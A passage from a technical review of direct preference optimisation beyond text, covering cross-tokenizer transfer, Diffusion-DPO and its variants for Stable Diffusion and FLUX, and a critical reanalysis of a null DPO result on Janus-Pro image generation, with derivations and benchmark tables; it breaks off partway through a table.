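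Re-encoding can also alter a model's own samples. A model may generate 725 as the two tokens "72" and "5", even though its tokenizer would encode the same text as one token. If the dataset stores only the text, DPO later trains on the single token. The model did not generate that token sequence and may assign it low probability, so the pair is not quite on-policy even though its text is unchanged.

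Preference labels pass easily between models with different tokenizers because they refer to whole texts, but token-level information is harder to transfer. *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) transfers it by grouping tokens into spans that cover exactly the same characters. For example, three Qwen tokens for the digits of 725 would match one Llama token. The log-probability of a span is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The method uses a larger teacher model as the reference for a smaller student, and it weights each span using two other versions of the teacher, one trained to prefer the better answers and one trained to prefer the worse. If all the weights were equal, the spans' log-probabilities would add up to that of the whole text, and the alignment would not affect the loss.

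With Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as the student, CTPD averaged 67.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 65.6 for DPO. When the student served as its own reference, the average was 65.3. The gain therefore depended on the stronger reference model and is weak evidence about the effect of the tokenizers.

None of these studies changed the tokenizer while keeping the model and the pairs fixed. TAB-PO covers both Llama and Qwen models, but the models also differ in size, architecture and training data. A controlled comparison would need two language models trained from scratch on the same data with different tokenizers, then tuned with DPO on the same pairs of texts.

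## Stable Diffusion: preferences learned through denoising error

Stable Diffusion is a family of diffusion models that generate images from text prompts. The exact output probabilities of such models are impractical to compute, so in 2023 Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to compare how well a model removes noise from the preferred and rejected images. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, has since improved several generations of image models. In one study, however, it ruined a large model at one learning rate and barely changed it at another, so the outcome can depend as much on the training settings as on the kind of output.

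Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture rather than on its pixels. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of numbers called a latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers. In the larger SDXL, the grid has 128 × 128 positions. Unlike VQ tokens, these numbers can take any value.

### From the probability of an image to an error in predicting noise

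Let y₀ be the finished latent and y₁ to y_T increasingly noisy versions of it, usually with T = 1,000. A fixed forward process adds the noise:

$$y_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;y_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. The model predicts ε from y_t, the step t and the prompt x.

The DPO loss needs the probability of y₀, which is an integral over every path of noisy latents that could have led to it:

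$$p_\theta(y_0\mid x)=\int p_\theta(y_{0:T}\mid x)\,dy_{1:T}$$

Nobody can compute this integral in practice. The probability of a single path is easy, because it is a product of T denoising steps and the model specifies a Gaussian distribution for each. Diffusion-DPO therefore assigns the reward to the whole path and penalises the KL divergence between distributions over paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between distributions over images. The loss becomes, as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) set out in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*,

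$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^w_{0:T}\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_{0:T}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^l_{0:T}\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_{0:T}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where the average covers the paths by which the model could have reached the two images.

The average sits inside the function −log σ, so the loss for one randomly chosen path is not an unbiased estimate. But −log σ is convex, and by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never larger than the average of its values. If two paths give 0 and 4 inside the sigmoid, for example, the loss at their average is 0.13, while the average of the two losses is 0.36. Training on random samples therefore minimises an upper bound. The log-ratio of a path is also a sum over T steps, which equals T times its average over a random step, so the bound requires only one step per image:

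$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta T\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^w_{t-1}\mid y^w_t,x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_{t-1}\mid y^w_t,x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^l_{t-1}\mid y^l_t,x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_{t-1}\mid y^l_t,x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

This still requires noisy latents from the model's own paths to a given image, which are impractical to sample. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the forward process, adding noise to the two images in each preference pair. Because this is an approximation, the resulting expression is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

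The forward process also makes the remaining terms simple. Given both y_t and y₀, the correct distribution for y_{t−1} is a known Gaussian. Averaged over this distribution, the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model is the difference between two KL divergences, one for each model. The variances are fixed, so this difference depends only on how far each model's mean lies from the correct mean, and that distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. Define the error change of an image as

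$$D(y)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,x)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t,t,x)\rVert^2$$

It is negative when the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference model does. The final loss, which Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) restate in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta T\,\omega_t\,[\,D(y^w)-D(y^l)\,]\big)$$

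averaged over pairs, steps and noise, where ω_t is a weight that depends on the step. Training lowers the prediction error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one. As in text, every pair starts with a loss of ln 2. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX predict the difference between the noise and the image instead of the noise alone, but the loss has the same form.

### How small an error change is enough

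Most training code treats the product of T and ω_t as a constant and absorbs it into β. *Diffusion-DPO*, the documentation for the VeRL-Omni training library, gives the expression inside the sigmoid as −(β/2)[D(y^w) − D(y^l)]. The library's default β is 2,000, thousands of times larger than the usual values for text.

Suppose β = 5,000 and the reference model's average squared error is 0.1000 on both images. If training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.0995 and raises the error on the rejected one to 0.1005, the error changes differ by 0.001. The sigmoid's input is then 2,500 × 0.001 = 2.5, and the loss is ln(1 + e^−2.5), or about 0.079. A half-percent change in each error has therefore reduced the loss from 0.693 to 0.079 and the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.08. With β = 2,000, the same change would give a loss of 0.31. With β = 100, the value in one of the library's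 example recipes, the loss would be 0.67, only slightly below its starting value.

The values of β are large partly because some implementations, including the one Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *ToPO*, average the squared error over all the numbers in the latent instead of summing it. The SD 1.5 latent has 16,384 numbers, so multiplying the average by 2,500 is the same as multiplying the sum by about 0.15. The values of β for text and images are therefore not comparable.

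The loss would also be 0.079 if the model became worse at denoising both images, with the error rising from 0.100 to 0.110 on the preferred image and to 0.111 on the rejected one.

### Visible structure and fine detail

Making ω_t constant changes what the loss measures. In the bound on an image's log-probability, the weight follows from the Gaussians. If v_t is the variance of the noise added at step t and the model uses the same variance when denoising, the weight on the summed squared error is

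$$\omega_t=\frac{v_t}{2(1-v_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

The noise schedule of SD 1.5 gives these values:

| Step | Noise as a share of the latent's variance | Weight in the likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.051 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.0066 |
| 500 | 72% | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.0061 |

The likelihood thus gives an error at step 1 about 150 times the weight of an equal error at step 500. The first ten steps are only one percent of all steps but have more than a fifth of the total weight. At these steps, the latent is almost clean and the model has only tiny deviations left to predict.

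This emphasis arises because specifying a latent twice as precisely can take up to one more bit for each of its 16,384 numbers, whether or not anyone could see the difference. An exact log-probability includes all these bits, so a model could gain many nats on a picture by predicting details no viewer would notice. With a constant weight, these details count for much less relative to the noisy steps, where the model settles the layout and main shapes. Diffusion-DPO therefore optimises a reweighted error rather than the image's probability, which is probably an advantage if people choose between images by their visible content.

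With these weights, if the difference of 0.001 in the example held at every step, the bound on the log-ratio of the two images would shift by a little over 100 nats in SD 1.5. This is roughly comparable to long text, where a large margin in nats can also come from very small changes at each position.

One weak point in the argument for visible structure is that the encoder has already reduced 786,432 pixel values to 16,384 numbers, and the decoder fills in much of the fine texture. A latent has fewer invisible details than the pixels do, so the choice of weights should matter less for Stable Diffusion than for a model that works on pixels.

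Equal weights also do not produce equal signals. Kang and colleagues divided the steps into ten intervals and measured the implicit reward on 500 image pairs in each. It was much smaller at the noisiest steps, so the preference signal is weakest at the steps that determine the composition. A constant weight reduces the emphasis on invisible detail but, by their measurements, does not shift it fully to structure. They proposed sampling the noisy steps more often and also giving them a larger weight, because more frequent sampling alone did not correct the imbalance enough.

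### What improved in SD 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3

Most Diffusion-DPO experiments use Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset in which people chose between two images for the same prompt. Excluding ties, which make up about 12 percent of the comparisons, it has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. Models such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Dreamlike generated the images, so the pairs are off-policy for SD 1.5.

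In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared images from tuned models and their starting models on the same prompts, using five automated scorers. PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward predict human preferences, CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the LAION classifier rates aesthetic appeal. The table shows how often the Diffusion-DPO model's image scored higher than the starting model's.

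| Scorer | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4% | 48.3% |
| HPS v2 | 69.5% | 63.4% |
| LAION aesthetics | 66.9% | 52.5% |
| CLIP | 57.5% | 48.4% |
| ImageReward | 63.5% | 59.1% |

The older model improved on every measure, but SDXL clearly improved on only two. These results are not fully independent of the training data, because PickScore was also trained on data from the Pick-a-Pic project.

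Human judgements are scarcer. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to versions with two and eight billion parameters, training only small added matrices instead of the full network. Raters preferred the tuned models both for following the prompt and for general quality. The test used 128 prompts with about three votes per comparison, or roughly 384 votes. Even if all votes were independent, a win rate from this sample would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers still made preference training part of the model's training and derived a faster version from the tuned weights.

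A blind study, however, suggests that Diffusion-DPO improves SDXL only slightly. Xu and colleagues asked 16 people to compare images from their own variant, ToPO, with images from the untrained model and from Diffusion-DPO, using 300 prompts. ToPO won 66.0 percent of comparisons against the untrained model and 63.3 percent against Diffusion-DPO. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and ties count as losses for ToPO, these figures imply that Diffusion-DPO would beat the untrained SDXL only about 53 percent of the time. This inference is rough because the raters did not compare those two models directly, but it agrees with the small gains in SDXL's automated scores.

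### When both errors rise

Fu and colleagues tracked the two errors separately while training SD 1.5. The difference between them widened as intended, but both errors rose. This is the counterpart of likelihood displacement in text, where probability falls instead of denoising error rising. Image quality scores rose early in training, then levelled off or fell. The images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts.

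When a language model gives preferred replies less probability, the lost probability can go to other good replies. Denoising errors don't have to balance out in this way, so a diffusion model can get worse at predicting noise on every image at once. A rising error on preferred images can therefore be a sign of general damage, but it isn't proof, because a model that moves toward other good images may also fit the ones in the dataset less well.

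The cause is the same conflict between gradients that *Stable Preference Optimization* described for text. Write L^w and L^l for the error changes of the preferred and rejected images, each multiplied by one half, and give the rejected image an adjustable weight λ, much as DPO-Shift does with its factor f. To first order, a gradient step of size η on L^w − λL^l changes the error on the preferred image by

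$$\Delta L^w\approx-\eta\,\big(\lVert\nabla L^w\rVert^2-\lambda\,\nabla L^w\!\cdot\nabla L^l\big)$$

If the inner product is zero or negative, any positive λ is safe. If it is positive, the error on the preferred image does not rise as long as

$$\lambda\le\frac{\lVert\nabla L^w\rVert^2}{\nabla L^w\!\cdot\nabla L^l}$$

Suppose that the gradients are (1, 0) for the preferred image and (2, 1) for the rejected one. Their inner product is 2 and the squared length of the preferred image's gradient is 1, so λ must not exceed one half if the error on the preferred image is not to increase. Ordinary DPO corresponds to λ = 1 and would increase that error by η.

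Computing this limit from the full parameter gradients made each training step about 70 percent slower. Diffusion-SDPO, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, uses the gradients with respect to the model's output instead. For a squared error, these are just the vectors of prediction errors, g^w and g^l, which training has already computed:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}}=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g^w\rVert^2}{g^w\!\cdot g^l}$$

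The method caps λ at 1. The constant μ, between 0 and 1, is a safety margin for the error in this shortcut. The guarantee holds only for small steps and only for the images in the current batch, and the shortcut weakens it further.

The following scores are averages over one set of prompts.

| Training | SD 1.5, HPS v2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS v2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
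| None | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised, on preferred images | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

On SD 1.5, the safeguard more than tripled the ImageReward score of Diffusion-DPO, but supervised training on only the preferred images did about as well. The best setting was μ = 0.9. When the two error vectors are similar, this setting reduces the weight of the rejected image to about one tenth, so the method comes close to supervised training.

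SDXL gave the opposite result. Supervised training made it worse, while both preference methods improved it. The likely reason is the source of the images. SD 1.5 can improve by imitating even an ordinary image from a newer model. SDXL already produces images at least that good, so imitation makes its output worse, and it can learn what to change only from the contrast between the two images in a pair.

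### One model, three outcomes

An experiment with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, shows that results depend heavily on the training run. Fu and colleagues trained the model on 186,000 pairs with β = 1,000. They used GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, to measure how well it followed prompts.

| Training | Learning rate | ImageReward | GenEval |
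|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.00001 | −0.78 | 0.23 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.0000001 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 0.00001 | 1.11 | 0.71 |

Diffusion-DPO destroyed much of what the model could do at the higher learning rate and changed almost nothing at one hundredth of that rate. Diffusion-SDPO learned from the same pairs, so the weak result at the lower rate does not mean the model could not learn from them. The experiment included no rate between the two, so it does not show that plain Diffusion-DPO must fail on FLUX.

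Overtraining can cause collapse even in a much simpler setting. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, trained a small diffusion model on points in a plane that formed eight clusters. They labelled four clusters as preferred and four as rejected. The model trained with Diffusion-DPO did not match the ideal distribution, and after long training its samples covered only part of it.

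Their remedy is to train briefly and amplify the change when generating images. At every denoising step, the system combines the predictions of the reference model and the tuned model:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Setting w = 1 gives the tuned model, and w = 2 doubles the change. In experiments with SD 1.5 and SDXL, Jiang and colleagues obtained higher reward scores and more diverse images than with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. A model can therefore learn a useful direction in a short run, even if the run itself changes the pictures only slightly.

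### Conflicting labels

A person may prefer an image for its style even though the other image in the pair follows the prompt better. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied five scorers to the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 and found that all five favoured the same image in only 20.79 percent of pairs. If each scorer chose independently at random, all five would agree on 6.25 percent. The scorers' standards therefore overlap, but on most pairs at least two scorers disagree about which image is better.

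This disagreement makes the signal harder to learn, because people may choose by style in one pair and by accuracy in the next. It does not prove that the human labels are wrong, since an overall choice can be sound even if the chosen image is worse in some respect.

Li and colleagues adjusted the shape of the loss to deal with this. Let p be the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the recorded choice, which is the sigmoid in the DPO loss. Their loss, Poly-DPO, is

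$$L=-\log p+\alpha\,(1-p)$$

Its gradient multiplies the usual weight of a pair, 1 − p, by a factor of 1 + αp. The best value for Pick-a-Pic v2 was α = 8, which gives these weights:

| Probability p of the recorded choice | Weight in DPO | Weight in Poly-DPO, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

DPO gives the largest weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned, and in a noisy dataset many of these may be misleading. Poly-DPO instead favors pairs on which the model is undecided. It also gives every pair a larger weight than DPO does, so some of its effect could come from larger updates rather than from emphasizing better pairs.

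On SD 1.5, the GenEval score (out of 100) was 42.3 before training, 43.0 after Diffusion-DPO and 49.9 after Poly-DPO. On prompts that give different objects different attributes, such as colours, Diffusion-DPO lowered the score from 4.6 to 3.8, while Poly-DPO raised it to 14.0. The overall scores on SDXL, in the same order, were 55.6, 58.0 and 60.3. Pick-a-Pic v2 therefore contains information about composition that the standard loss did not extract.

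Li and colleagues also built a dataset of one million pairs of 1,024-pixel images, divided equally among aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, rendered text, portraits and composition. Vision-language models chose the preferred image in each pair. In a check on images and videos, the models' choices matched the majority of human annotators 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.7 percent for the average individual annotator. On this dataset, the best value of α was close to zero, and α = 0 is ordinary DPO.

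The results for two larger models show the effect of supervised training on the preferred images separately from the effect of the preference training that followed. DPG-Bench tests models on long, detailed prompts. The last column shows the share of words the model rendered correctly in the image.

| Model and training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Rendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.69 | 84.2 | 44% |
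| + supervised training | 0.80 | 84.2 | 59% |
| + preference training | 0.83 | 87.7 | 70% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.69 | 83.8 | 49% |
| + supervised training | 0.75 | 83.6 | 21% |
| + preference training | 0.79 | 87.3 | 69% |

Supervised training produced most of the gain on GenEval, but preference training produced all of the gain on DPG-Bench. Supervised training had also made FLUX worse at rendering text, and preference training then made it better than it had been before supervised training. A loss of this kind can therefore change FLUX a great deal, although the result at the low learning rate was flat.

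The finding that clean data make a special loss unnecessary is plausible, but the new dataset differs from Pick-a-Pic v2 in more than its labels. Its images have higher resolution and come from newer models, and it has about 17 times as many prompts. Relabelling the old pairs with the new procedure would isolate the effect of the labels.

### A reference model far from the data

Preference data may also show something the starting model rarely produces. In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) call this divergence between the preference data and the reference model "reference mismatch". They estimated it for SDXL on five tasks, using an image-recognition network to compare generated images with those in the data. The mismatch was smallest for general preferences, followed in increasing order by cultural representation,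 safe generation and learning an artistic style. It was largest for personalisation, in which the model learns to depict a particular dog or object from a few photographs.

The DPO loss requires only that the error on the preferred image fall relative to the error on the rejected one. If the preferred images are cartoons and the model seldom draws cartoons, this difference can grow long before cartoons become likely. The method of Hong and colleagues, MaPO, therefore adds ordinary training on the preferred image and drops the reference model. With E^w and E^l for the squared prediction errors on the two images, its loss is

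$$L=E^w-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\varphi(E^w)-\varphi(E^l)\big),\qquad \varphi(z)=\left(\frac{z}{e^z-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

The function φ decreases from 1 towards 0 as the error grows, so the difference inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1. The second term therefore cannot fall below 0.31 before division by β. Once the error on the rejected image is large, raising it further barely lowers the loss, unlike in DPO.

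In the three tasks with the same training set-up, MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch and was largest for cartoon style. With 5,000 training pairs, MaPO produced landscapes in the new style, while Diffusion-DPO did not render the style properly. Supervised training did worse than MaPO in all three tasks, so the comparison with the rejected image helped. Since MaPO changes both the reference model and the loss, the experiment does not show that the reference model caused Diffusion-DPO's weaker results. For general preferences, where the mismatch is smallest, MaPO and Diffusion-DPO had nearly the same PickScore and HPS results in Hong and colleagues' evaluation, and Diffusion-DPO scored higher on both in Xu and colleagues' evaluation.

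Kang and colleagues let the reference model change during training. When they replaced it with the current model every 32 updates, SD 1.5 lost the ability to generate plausible images. The method worked when they stopped replacing the reference after its estimated divergence from the original model passed a threshold. Together with the heavier weight on noisy steps, this raised the average win rate against the original SD 1.5 from 69.4 to 78.8 percent on Pick-a-Pic prompts. Changing the reference thus allows larger changes to the trained model, but the reference's divergence from the original still needs a limit. Supervised training, which uses no rejected images, reached 76.8 percent, so much of the improvement on this older model is again available without them.

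### Which part of the picture decided the choice

A preference label applies to a whole image, but the reason for it may lie in a small area. A rater may prefer one of two robot pictures because the number on the robot's chest is legible, even though the pictures also differ in pose, lighting and background. Diffusion-DPO spreads the comparison evenly over the latent and the denoising steps.

ToPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, estimates a better distribution from the pair itself:

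1. The frozen reference model receives both images with the same noise, at four noise levels, and predicts the noise.
2. At each position, the method measures how much the squared errors on the two images differ. Averages of these differences give one weight for each position and one for each noise level.
3. The model's cross-attention, which links words in the prompt to areas of the picture, raises the weight of differences in areas that correspond to the prompt's content words.
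4. The Diffusion-DPO loss then uses these weights for the error changes.

The weights determine where the update acts, regardless of which image was preferred. The preference label sets the update's direction. In a controlled test, words for the colour, shape or texture that differed between the images received 26 to 40 percent more weight than comparable words. ToPO also adds a smaller term based on the average of the two images.

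On SDXL, ToPO raised the GenEval average from 0.592 for Diffusion-DPO to 0.617, while PickScore hardly changed (22.26 and 22.27). The gains on SD 1.5 look larger, but there ToPO started from a model that had already had supervised training on the preferred images:

| SD 1.5 model | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, published model | 20.95 | 0.459 |
| Supervised model, from which ToPO started | 21.18 | 0.488 |
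| ToPO with uniform weights | 21.24 | 0.471 |
| ToPO with randomly rearranged weights | 21.38 | 0.493 |
| ToPO | 21.54 | 0.509 |

ToPO gained 0.36 points on PickScore over its actual starting point, and comparing it with the published Diffusion-DPO model overstates this gain as 0.59. Preference training with uniform weights lowered the supervised model's GenEval score.

The run with rearranged weights used the same weight values as ToPO but put them in the wrong places, and it still achieved about half of ToPO's advantage over uniform weights. Some of ToPO's benefit may come from uneven weights as such, perhaps because they vary the updates, and the rest from putting the weights where the images differ. Each of these variants was trained only once, so the split is uncertain. A separate comparison, with three random seeds per method and the same starting model and number of updates, confirmed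 that ToPO beats Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 by all five automated scores.

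## Janus-Pro: one image model, a null result and a large gain

Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answers questions about images and generates images one VQ token at a time. Two studies trained it with DPO on pairs of images. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, raised its average score on a benchmark of complex prompts from 39 to as much as 58 points. Rao and Rachuri (2026) found no improvement and concluded that discrete image tokens probably prevent DPO from working. Discrete tokens alone cannot explain the failure, because DPO worked on the same model family in the first study.

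### A few hundred pairs and an unchanged model

Janus-Pro handles images in two ways. One encoder turns a picture into features for answering questions about it, while a separate VQ tokenizer supplies the tokens for generation. Both tasks share one language model. Rao and Rachuri trained this shared part with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

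$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

A and B are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension r, which is 64 here. B starts at zero, so the model starts unchanged. The layer that predicts image tokens was also trainable.

The image pairs came from about 400 captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. In each pair, the preferred image was the real photograph and the rejected one was Janus-Pro's picture for the same caption. The final set contained the 288 pairs in which CLIP scored the photograph as the better match for the caption. A comparison set contained 1,300 pairs of text answers to questions about images. Janus-Pro generated both answers in each pair, and the preferred one covered more of what the COCO captions mention.

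Every run had 1,000 updates with one pair per update, a learning rate of 0.000001 and, by default, β = 0.1. The image run therefore went through its data about three and a half times, while the text run did not complete a single pass. The results for the seven-billion-parameter model were:

| | Trained on text pairs | Trained on image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.219 | 0.691 |
| KL divergence per output | 3.84 nats | 0.041 nats |
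| Score on the trained task, before | 2.49 (scale of 0 to 6) | 26.87 (CLIPScore) |
| Change in that score | +0.26 | −0.13 |

CLIPScore is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of an image and its prompt. Three other measures (image quality, variety and predicted human preference) also stayed almost the same. In the one-billion-parameter model, training on image pairs lowered CLIPScore from 25.10 to 24.13.

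Real photographs differ from generated pictures in many ways, so Rao and Rachuri repeated the experiment with pairs in which Janus-Pro generated both images. For each of 200 captions, they sampled one picture with little randomness and one with more, then used CLIP scores to pick the preferred one. Training the larger model on the 153 pairs whose scores clearly differed changed CLIPScore by −0.16.

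Their explanation is that the model cannot tell the preferred token sequence from the rejected one. They argue that image quality depends on all 576 tokens together, while DPO's log-probability splits into 576 separate terms that each carry little information about quality. If so, each pair would provide almost no signal, and adding more pairs wouldn't help.

### What a loss of ln 2 can show

The final loss does not support this explanation. A loss of 0.691 is barely below ln 2 (about 0.693), the starting loss of every DPO run. It corresponds to an average margin of about 0.04 nats, compared with about 14 nats for the text run if all its pairs had the same margin. The loss and the KL divergence both indicate that the model had hardly moved, but they don't explain why.

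The margin measures only how much the difference between the two sequences' log-probabilities has changed since training began. The loss therefore doesn't support Rao and Rachuri's interpretation that the model gives the sequences nearly equal probabilities. Even if the reference model gave a photograph a log-probability 500 nats lower than the generated picture's, the loss for that pair would start at ln 2. Comparing the reference model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected images would test the interpretation directly.

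The argument about separate terms also has a gap. Janus-Pro predicts each token from the prompt and all earlier tokens, so the product of these predictions can represent any distribution over whole images, including one that favours good composition. Splitting the log-probability into a sum therefore loses no information. Learning which of the 576 predictions should change may still be hard, but long text answers pose the same problem.

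The adapters moved the model by a KL divergence of 3.84 nats on text, so Rao and Rachuri conclude that they had enough capacity to learn. A rank of 64 therefore does not prevent change in general, but 1,000 small updates may still have been too few for images. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, normally moves a parameter by no more than the learning rate at each update. With a schedule that gradually lowers the rate to zero, no adapter weight could move by much more than 0.0005 over the run. FLUX, the diffusion model that barely changed at a low learning rate, later improved a good deal under a different training recipe, so a flat result at one rate is weak evidence of what a model can learn.

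### Large gradients that seldom agree

The size of a pair's gradient directly tests whether the pair carries any signal. If the two sequences were the same to the model, the push towards one would cancel the push against the other, leaving a gradient of zero. Rao and Rachuri measured the gradients of 200 image pairs and 200 text pairs, and found that those from image pairs were about 14 times larger. This contradicts the claim that each image pair contributes a negligible gradient.

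They attribute the gradient's size mainly to the number of tokens, since an image has about nine times as many as an average text answer. That probably overstates the effect of token count. For sequences sampled from the model itself, the gradients of different tokens' log-probabilities are uncorrelated, so the size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Nine times as many tokens would make the gradient only three times as large, and the remaining factor of almost five would have to come from larger gradients per token. Image tokens could have larger gradients if they are harder to predict than words, because uncertain tokens have larger gradients than predictable ones.

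A large gradient helps with new pictures only if different pairs push the model in similar directions. The cosine similarity between two gradients measures this, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. It averaged 0.040 between consecutive text pairs and 0.006 between consecutive image pairs. Both values are small, as is normal for vectors with millions of entries, but further above zero than chance would explain.

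Suppose N gradients have equal length and an average cosine of c. When they are added up, the part they share grows in proportion to N, while the part peculiar to each pair grows only with √N. The ratio of the shared part to the rest is roughly √(Nc):

| Pairs | Average cosine | Shared part relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 288 image pairs | 0.0063 | 1.3 |
| 5,600 image pairs | 0.0063 | 5.9 |
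| 1,300 text pairs | 0.0405 | 7.3 |

The middle row uses the dataset size from Tong and colleagues' study. It assumes that the pairs in that dataset agree as much as Rao and Rachuri's, which nobody has measured. On that assumption, 5,600 image pairs would give nearly as clear a direction as 1,300 text pairs, while 288 image pairs would give a noisy one. More data could therefore help even if each pair carries little information.

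The text pairs may agree partly because many of them favor longer answers. Answers from the model trained on text averaged 63 words, up from 54, and Rao and Rachuri attribute 42 percent of the gain in the text score to the added length.

Weak agreement between the pairs' gradients does not so easily explain why the training loss never fell, though it can explain why a model would fit its training pairs without producing better pictures for new prompts. To first order, a step of a given length along one pair's gradient reduces a second pair's loss in proportion to the size of the second pair's gradient times the cosine between the two gradients. If the text gradient's size is set to 1, the product is 1 × 0.0405 = 0.04 for text and 14 × 0.0063 = 0.09 for images. AdamW makes the step length nearly independent of the gradient's size, so by this estimate the image loss should have fallen about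 twice as fast as the text loss, or about half as fast at the low end of the sampling error. Repeated passes over the same image pairs should have lowered it further.

The estimate is crude because it multiplies averages, ignores AdamW's separate rescaling of each parameter, and assumes that pairs of the same kind agree as much during training as they did before it. Still, it predicts a margin of at least several nats, and the observed margin was 0.04. Either the image gradients changed direction after very small steps, or the updates in the image run had less effect than expected from the settings. A simple check would be to train repeatedly on one image pair, as Razin and colleagues did with one-word answers. If the margin still did not grow, the training procedure would be at fault, but if it grew quickly, we would still need to explain why learning from one pair did not carry over to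 others.

### How small a change the test could detect

Rao and Rachuri scored 200 images from the original model and 600 from each trained one. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the standard errors of the average CLIPScores were 0.260 before training and 0.147 after training on image pairs. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$\sqrt{0.260^2+0.147^2}\approx 0.30$$

A change must exceed about 1.96 times this value, or 0.59 points, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The measured change of −0.13 is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.71 to a gain of 0.46. Comparing images prompt by prompt would have made the test more sensitive if both models had received the same prompts.

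Whether 0.6 points is a lot depends on how much CLIPScore changes when a model really improves. Tong and colleagues' benchmark, T2I-CompBench, uses CLIPScore for one category, prompts about actions and other non-spatial relations. DPO raised that score by only 0.7 to 1.0 points, while the same runs raised scores in other categories by 20 points or more. The comparison is rough because the prompts and probably the version of CLIP differ between the studies, but it suggests that an improvement as large as Tong and colleagues' could change CLIPScore by barely more than the detection limit.

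The larger model's loss and KL divergence show independently that the image run changed it very little, so the insensitive test alone does not explain the null result. The smaller model's score dropped by 0.97 points, which is more than three standard errors if its scores varied about as much as the larger model's. Its images did change, for the worse, under the same learning rate and number of updates, so "resists DPO" describes only the larger model.

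### Training on text and image preferences together

Rao and Rachuri originally aimed to train image understanding and image generation together, since both use the same language model. They describe their study as the first to do so, but *HermesFlow* (2025) had already combined preference pairs for the two abilities in a method called Pair-DPO.

The main concern turned out to be the difference in size between the text and image gradients, rather than conflict between the tasks. In the larger model, the average cosine between the two gradients was −0.0001, so the two kinds of training push in unrelated directions. But the image gradient is 14 times as long, so it makes up nearly all of the sum when the two are simply added. Only about 7 percent of the step's length then lies in the direction of the text gradient.

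Rao and Rachuri tried two kinds of remedy. PCGrad, an existing method, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Since there was almost nothing to remove, it should have made little difference. The alternative is to weight the tasks so that both contribute equally. With g_U for the text gradient and g_G for the image gradient, the text weight is

$$w_U=\frac{\lVert g_G\rVert}{\lVert g_U\rVert+\lVert g_G\rVert}\approx\frac{14}{14+1}\approx 0.93$$

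The table shows how each form of training changed the text score and CLIPScore.

| Training | 7B, text | 7B, images | 1B, text | 1B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs only | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
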